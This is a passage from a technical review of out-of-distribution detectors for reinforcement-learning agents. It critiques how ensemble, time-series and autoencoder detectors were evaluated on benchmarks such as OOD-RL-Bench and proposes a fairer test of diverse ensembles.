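Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that ensembles detect best overall, except on the pendulum. However, each figure is the best of five trials on whichever change to the environment suited the method best. Using the best trial favours methods whose results vary widely, because the best of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. When the pole was four times its usual length, a change for which both methods have results from all five trials, the ensemble's average was only slightly higher than DropConnect's (0.883 against 0.880), though its results were more consistent.

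On the pendulum, the published ensemble results are for a very short or very light pole, and the dropout results are for a long pole, a heavy pole or strong gravity. Part of the gap between their scores may therefore come from the changes to the environment rather than the detectors. The Pong results are easier to compare, since both methods were tested on the same corruptions, and the ranking depended on the corruption. On moderate motion blur the ensemble averaged 0.897 and DropConnect 0.695, but on moderate random noise DropConnect scored higher, with 0.681 to the ensemble's 0.635.

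### Noise with a pattern in time

Nasvytis and colleagues use a broader definition, under which any sensory or semantic anomaly makes an environment OOD. They object that earlier tests relied on noise that is independent at every step, or on a constant change such as stronger gravity. A smudge on a camera lens, by contrast, distorts a long run of images in the same way. They imitated such faults with noise that partly carries over from one step to the next:

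Yₜ = φ · Yₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where Yₜ is the noise at step t and εₜ is a new random amount. With φ = 0.95, a reading that is 10 units too high will be about 9.5 units too high at the next step. In a second version, the noise carries over from two steps earlier.

The agent learned its policy under uncorrelated noise. At a random moment in each test episode, the noise became correlated over time but kept the same magnitude, so individual readings looked normal and only the pattern across readings changed. Some tests added the noise to the agent's observations, and others added it to the state itself, which altered the dynamics. Two tests used a series of pure noise.

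Pure noise shows why a one-step prediction model fails here. A model trained on uncorrelated noise learns that the current reading does not help predict the next one, so it always predicts the average. Because the magnitude of the noise stays the same, the model's errors are as large after the change as before. This should give an AUROC of about 0.5, and the dynamics ensemble scored 0.51.

To catch such patterns, Nasvytis and colleagues developed DEXTER, which computes several hundred statistics of each sensor's last ten readings, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive readings. An isolation forest then scores these statistics. The forest is a set of trees that split the data at random values, and readings count as unusual if a few splits separate them from the rest. DEXTER is an ensemble in the sense that it averages the scores for the different sensors,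 but it does not use disagreement between them.

DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 30 of the 32 tests with correlated noise. Nasvytis and colleagues also ran both detectors on the disturbances that Haider and colleagues had introduced. Averaging their results by type of test gives:

| Test | Dynamics ensemble | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise alone | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Correlated noise in observations | 0.59 | 0.83 |
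| Correlated noise in the dynamics | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Older disturbances, minor | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Older disturbances, severe | 0.93 | 0.65 |

Nasvytis and colleagues attribute the reversal in the last row to DEXTER's need for a window of readings, and suggest combining the two detectors. But DEXTER's AUROC was also lower for severe disturbances than for minor ones, which is odd for a detector that responds to the disturbance. The before-and-after labels may be part of the reason, since a score that rises during any episode, disturbed or not, would have an AUROC above 0.5 even if it detected nothing.

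Results for a simpler detector raise the same suspicion. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaced DEXTER's 794 statistics with two: the average of the window and the similarity of the latest reading to the earlier ones. The detector beat DEXTER in 10 of 12 tests with correlated noise in the dynamics, and it trained in about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for the dynamics ensemble and 20 minutes for DEXTER. On the older disturbances, however, its AUROC was exactly the same for the minor and severe versions in 7 of 10 cases, so it may be responding to something other than the disturbance.

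To decide when to raise an alarm, Nasvytis and colleagues add up evidence over time. If Aₜ is the anomaly score at step t and Ā is its average on clean data, the running total is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā).

The detector raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold, chosen so that about 1% of clean episodes exceed it. Suppose the clean average is 1 and the threshold is 3. A single score of 2 adds 1 to the total and raises no alarm, but a steady score of 1.2 adds 0.2 at each step and raises an alarm at the sixteenth.

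When the cart-and-pole observations contained correlated noise, this rule took 13 to 23 steps to raise an alarm with DEXTER's scores and 79 to 199 with the dynamics ensemble's. Under severe disturbances of the cart and pole, the ensemble needed only one to three steps. A detector can rank steps almost perfectly and still raise its alarm too late to be useful. When a strong outside force acted on the Reacher arm, the ensemble had an AUROC of 0.98 but took about 201 steps on average, almost the whole episode.

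### A definition based on transitions

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* defines a transition as OOD if its probability differs between training and deployment. This covers the two cases that the paper distinguishes, unfamiliar states and altered dynamics. It excludes a familiar move that leads towards unfamiliar states several steps later, because the move itself still has its usual outcome. If bootstrapping made a value ensemble disagree about such a move, the early warning would count as a false alarm.

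The condition they use in practice compares the observed next state with the average next state in training. Suppose a familiar action moves the agent to position 0 or 100 with equal probability. The average is 50, so both outcomes differ from it and count as OOD. The researchers intend this because they also consider highly random transitions hazardous. But a detector built on this condition cannot distinguish unfamiliar transitions from familiar ones that are highly random.

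Their detector has five variational autoencoders, which use the current state to help reconstruct the next one. They differ only in their random starting weights, so the ensemble is homogeneous. To calibrate it, the researchers collect reconstruction errors in the training environment and set the threshold at the δ-quantile of those errors, for a chosen δ. The detector raises an alarm only if the errors of all five autoencoders reach the threshold.

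According to the paper, this guarantees a true positive rate of 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, the threshold is the 5th percentile of familiar errors, so a single autoencoder would also flag 95% of familiar transitions. Five autoencoders with independent errors would all flag a familiar transition in 77% of cases (0.95⁵), compared with 95% for five with identical errors. Diversity therefore reduces false alarms under this rule, but it can also cause missed detections, because a small error from one autoencoder is enough to prevent an alarm. The researchers acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate.

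Conformal prediction can use familiar data to guarantee a limit on false alarms, but the claimed detection rate does not follow from the calibration, which uses no OOD transitions. For a single autoencoder, that rate would hold if OOD errors tended to be at least as large as familiar ones. But if a fault froze a robot in place, each next state would equal the current one. An autoencoder that had learned to copy most of the current state might reconstruct these transitions almost perfectly, and the detector would then miss them all.

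The experiments used four simulated environments. Each had 1,000 unchanged episodes, 500 with perturbed actions and 500 with randomly altered physics. An alarm ended the episode. In the unchanged episodes, the researchers treated rarely visited states, such as a pendulum swinging at high speed, as OOD. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the four environments. A dash marks a test that the researchers considered outside a detector's purpose.

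| Detector | Unfamiliar states | Altered physics | Perturbed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five autoencoders | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Dynamics ensemble | – | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| DEXTER | – | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| DropConnect | 0.63 | 0.64 | – |
| Value uncertainty from dropout | 0.83 | 0.56 | – |

The detectors rank differently in each column of the table. Value uncertainty nearly matched the autoencoders on unfamiliar states but was close to chance on altered physics. DEXTER was weak on altered physics but was the best, by a small margin, on perturbed actions. The value-based method was the dropout version of the detector by Sedlmeier and colleagues. They got their best results from bootstrapped heads with random prior functions, so the table gives little evidence about value ensembles.

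Some of the altered episodes may also have been almost normal. The researchers drew the pendulum's gravity from a range of 0.1 to 50, for example, which includes its training value of 10.

### Faults in flight and faults in the record

OOD-RL-Bench, from July 2026, tests more kinds of fault on a single agent. Mittag and colleagues trained a deep Q-network to land a craft in the LunarLander simulation. The agent observes eight numbers describing the craft's position, velocity, tilt, rotation and whether each leg touches the ground, and it fires one of three engines or none. Eight detectors learned from the same 30 clean flights of up to 500 steps. The researchers then recorded 20 flights for each of nine faults, with the fault always beginning at step 166.

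They inserted five of the faults into finished recordings. These faults add noise to the readings, set some readings to zero, shuffle them over time, shift them all into a new range or delay them by up to ten steps. Editing a recording allows every detector to be tested on the same flight and provides an exact clean copy for comparison.

The other four faults acted during the flight. In one, an engine command got stuck. In the other three, the craft moved further than it should, either at every step, by an amount that built up over 200 steps, or only when the policy fired the main engine. Editing a recording could not reproduce these faults, because the policy reacts to the drifting craft and steers it into states that the clean flight never reached.

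A policy would also react to a faulty sensor. If noise made the lander appear tilted, the policy would fire a side engine and actually tilt it. The edited recordings leave out these reactions and their effects, so a sensor fault might be easier or harder to detect in operation than in the benchmark.

### Scores that rise during a normal flight

Anomaly scores vary even in a clean flight, as the lander descends, slows down and touches the ground. To measure this, Mittag and colleagues labelled every step from 166 onwards in clean flights as anomalous, although these flights contained no anomaly. A detector whose scores did not drift during a flight would have an AUROC of 0.5. Ensemble disagreement scored 0.669 and dynamics error 0.675. The highest score, 0.812, came from a detector that measures how quickly a flight diverges from a similar recorded one.

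To keep this drift from counting as detection, Mittag and colleagues compare the scores after the fault began with those from a clean flight over the same steps. Take a detector whose score rises by 1 at every step, and a fault that begins at step 4:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean flight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Fault with no effect on the score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
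| Fault that adds 2 to the score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Within either faulty flight, every score from step 4 onwards is higher than every earlier one, so both faults give an AUROC of 1. When the faulty and clean flights are compared at matched times, the ineffective fault has the same scores as the clean flight (4, 5 and 6), so its AUROC is 0.5. The other fault has scores of 6, 7 and 8. The faulty score is higher in eight of the nine pairs and tied in one, which gives an AUROC of 8.5/9, or 0.94.

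The correction removes the inflation but can undervalue a detector whose scores drift over time. If the fault added only 0.5, each faulty score would still exceed the clean score at the same step. However, the benchmark pools the steps, so it also compares the faulty score of 4.5 with the clean scores of 5 and 6, and the AUROC is only 6/9. A threshold that rose with time could detect this fault without error.

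Mittag and colleagues also report a simpler correction, which subtracts the clean-flight AUROC from the raw one and adds 0.5. They treat it only as a diagnostic, which is sensible because a detector with a clean-flight AUROC of 0.675 could score at most 0.825, even if all its scores under faults were higher than every clean score.

With live faults, faulty and clean runs matched by time can be in different situations. If a fault delays the landing, the faulty craft may still be in the air when the clean one is on the ground, and a detector that gives higher scores to flying craft than to landed ones will separate them. Mittag and colleagues deliberately include such differences because the fault causes them.

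### Results at matched times

The table shows each detector's results averaged over the nine faults. The second column gives the AUROC on clean flights with the false labels, and the delay is the number of steps from the start of the fault to the first alarm.

| Score | Clean flights | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics error | 0.675 | 0.874 | 0.378 | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | 0.642 | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49.2 |
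| Estimated density | 0.376 | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.669 | 0.720 | 0.642 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder error | 0.457 | 0.705 | 0.668 | 130.3 |
| Distance from the average | 0.661 | 0.649 | 0.743 | 108.9 |
| Divergence from similar flights | 0.812 | 0.539 | 0.742 | 261.6 |
| Running total of deviations | 0.637 | 0.495 | 0.806 | 145.5 |

The divergence detector's results show how much drift can inflate a score. Its average AUROC was 0.901 when late steps were compared with early ones. Among the raw figures that Mittag and colleagues discuss, only dynamics error scored higher. Matching the steps by time reduced the divergence detector's average to 0.539.

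Ensemble disagreement detected some faults but did clearly worse than dynamics error. The ensemble's members were trained on different resamples of the data to predict the next state, and the score was the variance of their predictions. Unlike the variance that Haider and colleagues tested, this score left out the noise that the members predict. It still did worse than dynamics error, so predicted noise alone probably does not explain the gap.

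Disagreement was not the best score for any single fault:

| Fault | Applied | Best score | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings | afterwards | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.1 |
| Readings set to zero | afterwards | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.000 | 0.9 |
| Shuffled readings | afterwards | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.0 |
| Readings in a new range | afterwards | Estimated density | 0.997 | 0.006 | 0.0 |
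| Delayed readings | afterwards | Dynamics error | 0.697 | 0.846 | 322.8 |
| Stuck engine | live | Estimated density | 0.919 | 0.509 | 45.3 |
| Larger movements | live | Dynamics error | 0.927 | 0.170 | 297.3 |
| Larger movements, main engine only | live | Dynamics error | 0.636 | 0.876 | 334.0 |
| Gradually larger movements | live | Dynamics error | 0.869 | 0.487 | 326.1 |

The overall ranking depends on the mix of faults. On the four faults where dynamics error was best, it averaged 0.78, compared with 0.68 for time-series features. On the other five, the published averages imply about 0.95 for dynamics error and 0.97 for time-series features. A benchmark with more sensor faults would have put time-series features first.

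Detection performance also depends on how severe the fault is. When Mittag and colleagues made each movement 15% larger than normal, dynamics error had an AUROC of 0.608. At 2.2 times the normal movement, its AUROC was 0.927. A detector that responds to the fault should score steadily higher as the fault grows, as dynamics error does here, but many of the earlier results for DEXTER and its two-statistic successor do not show this pattern.

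The low score for the main-engine fault may partly reflect the labels, which mark every step after the fault starts as anomalous, even when the main engine is off and the craft moves normally. If the engine fired on a quarter of the steps and the fault did not affect the others, a perfect detector would score 1 on that quarter and 0.5 on the rest, or 0.625 overall. The actual maximum is probably higher, because the extra movement takes the craft into different states. Labeling only the affected transitions would show how much of the low score is due to the labels.

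### Ranking well and warning in time

Dynamics error had the best AUROC and the longest delay. When the movements became larger, its AUROC was 0.927, but it took 297 of the remaining 334 steps to raise an alarm. Time-series features had an AUROC of 0.899 and took only 27 steps.

The threshold explains the difference. Most detectors in the benchmark use a high percentile of the clean scores, but Mittag and colleagues set the threshold for dynamics error at the highest score on any held-out clean transition. Suppose clean scores mostly lie near 1 but reach 10 once, at a hard touchdown. If a fault raises the scores to 5, they exceed nearly all the clean scores but stay below the threshold of 10.

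The delays in the table therefore reflect differences in thresholds as much as differences in detectors. A short delay may also come from false alarms. A detector that raised alarms at random on 2% of steps would have an average delay of 49 steps, almost the same as that of time-series features, but it would also raise about ten false alarms in a clean flight of 500 steps. In the benchmark, the running total of deviations had the shortest delay for the main-engine fault, 146 steps, but its AUROC of 0.470 was close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

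A fair comparison of delays would require setting every detector's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate on clean flights. Nasvytis and colleagues came close by aiming for alarms in 1% of clean episodes for both DEXTER and the dynamics ensemble.

### A fair test of designed diversity

None of these benchmarks tested a deliberately diverse ensemble, so they can't show whether one detects more than a homogeneous ensemble. OOD-RL-Bench also lacks an ensemble of value models, and its results come from one environment and one policy. However, Mittag and colleagues have released the code and the trained policy, and adding a detector requires only one function that fits it to clean flights and another that scores a flight. Researchers could use this code to compare diverse and homogeneous ensembles, then extend the comparison to other environments.

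A benchmark of ensemble diversity would fix one policy and one set of clean recordings for each environment. Every critic would estimate the value of that policy, since critics of different policies can have good reason to disagree about familiar states. The homogeneous ensemble would rely on random starting weights for its diversity. Each diverse ensemble would add one other source: random prior functions of equal scale, a mixture of categorical and quantile models, a gradient-diversity term, or training to disagree on perturbed simulations. All the ensembles would use the same formula to score disagreement, so that gains from a better formula would not be mistaken for gains from diversity.

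The diverse and homogeneous ensembles need the same number of members, because the noise in a variance estimate depends on that number. A diversity term adds work to every update, and perturbed simulations take time to run, so the comparison should also include a second homogeneous ensemble that uses the same total computation as the diverse one, with more members or wider networks. That total should include tuning. If researchers try thirty settings of a diversity term but only one homogeneous ensemble, the best of the thirty has an advantage from selection alone.

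The ensembles being compared also need members that are equally accurate on familiar inputs. Otherwise, a difference in detection might reflect how well the members fit the data rather than how diverse they are. For critics, one can measure accuracy by comparing each prediction on a held-out clean flight with the discounted reward the agent went on to collect. One can then adjust the weight of the diversity term until the ensembles' average errors match. If no weight achieves this without removing the diversity, that finding is worth reporting.

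Researchers should test detectors on kinds of shift that they did not use for training or tuning. If an ensemble was trained to disagree about heavier robots, the tests should include noisy sensors, stuck motors and unfamiliar places as well as other masses. Researchers could tune on all kinds of shift but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each kind. Methods that use perturbed simulations also need a single-network baseline trained on the same data.

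The researchers would report the matched-time AUROC, the false-positive rate at 95% detection, and the detection delay at a common rate of false alarms per clean episode separately for each kind of shift, because an average over all shifts can hide a reversal like the one between dynamics error and time-series features.

Each repetition has to be a separately trained ensemble, because hundreds of steps from one flight are far from independent. In the 2021 benchmark, the ensemble's AUROC on the long pole had a standard deviation of 0.064 between trials. With that much variation, an experiment would need about 26 ensembles of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05 at the usual 5% significance level. For a difference of 0.1, seven would be enough. The experiment should also cover several policies per environment, because each policy makes different states familiar.
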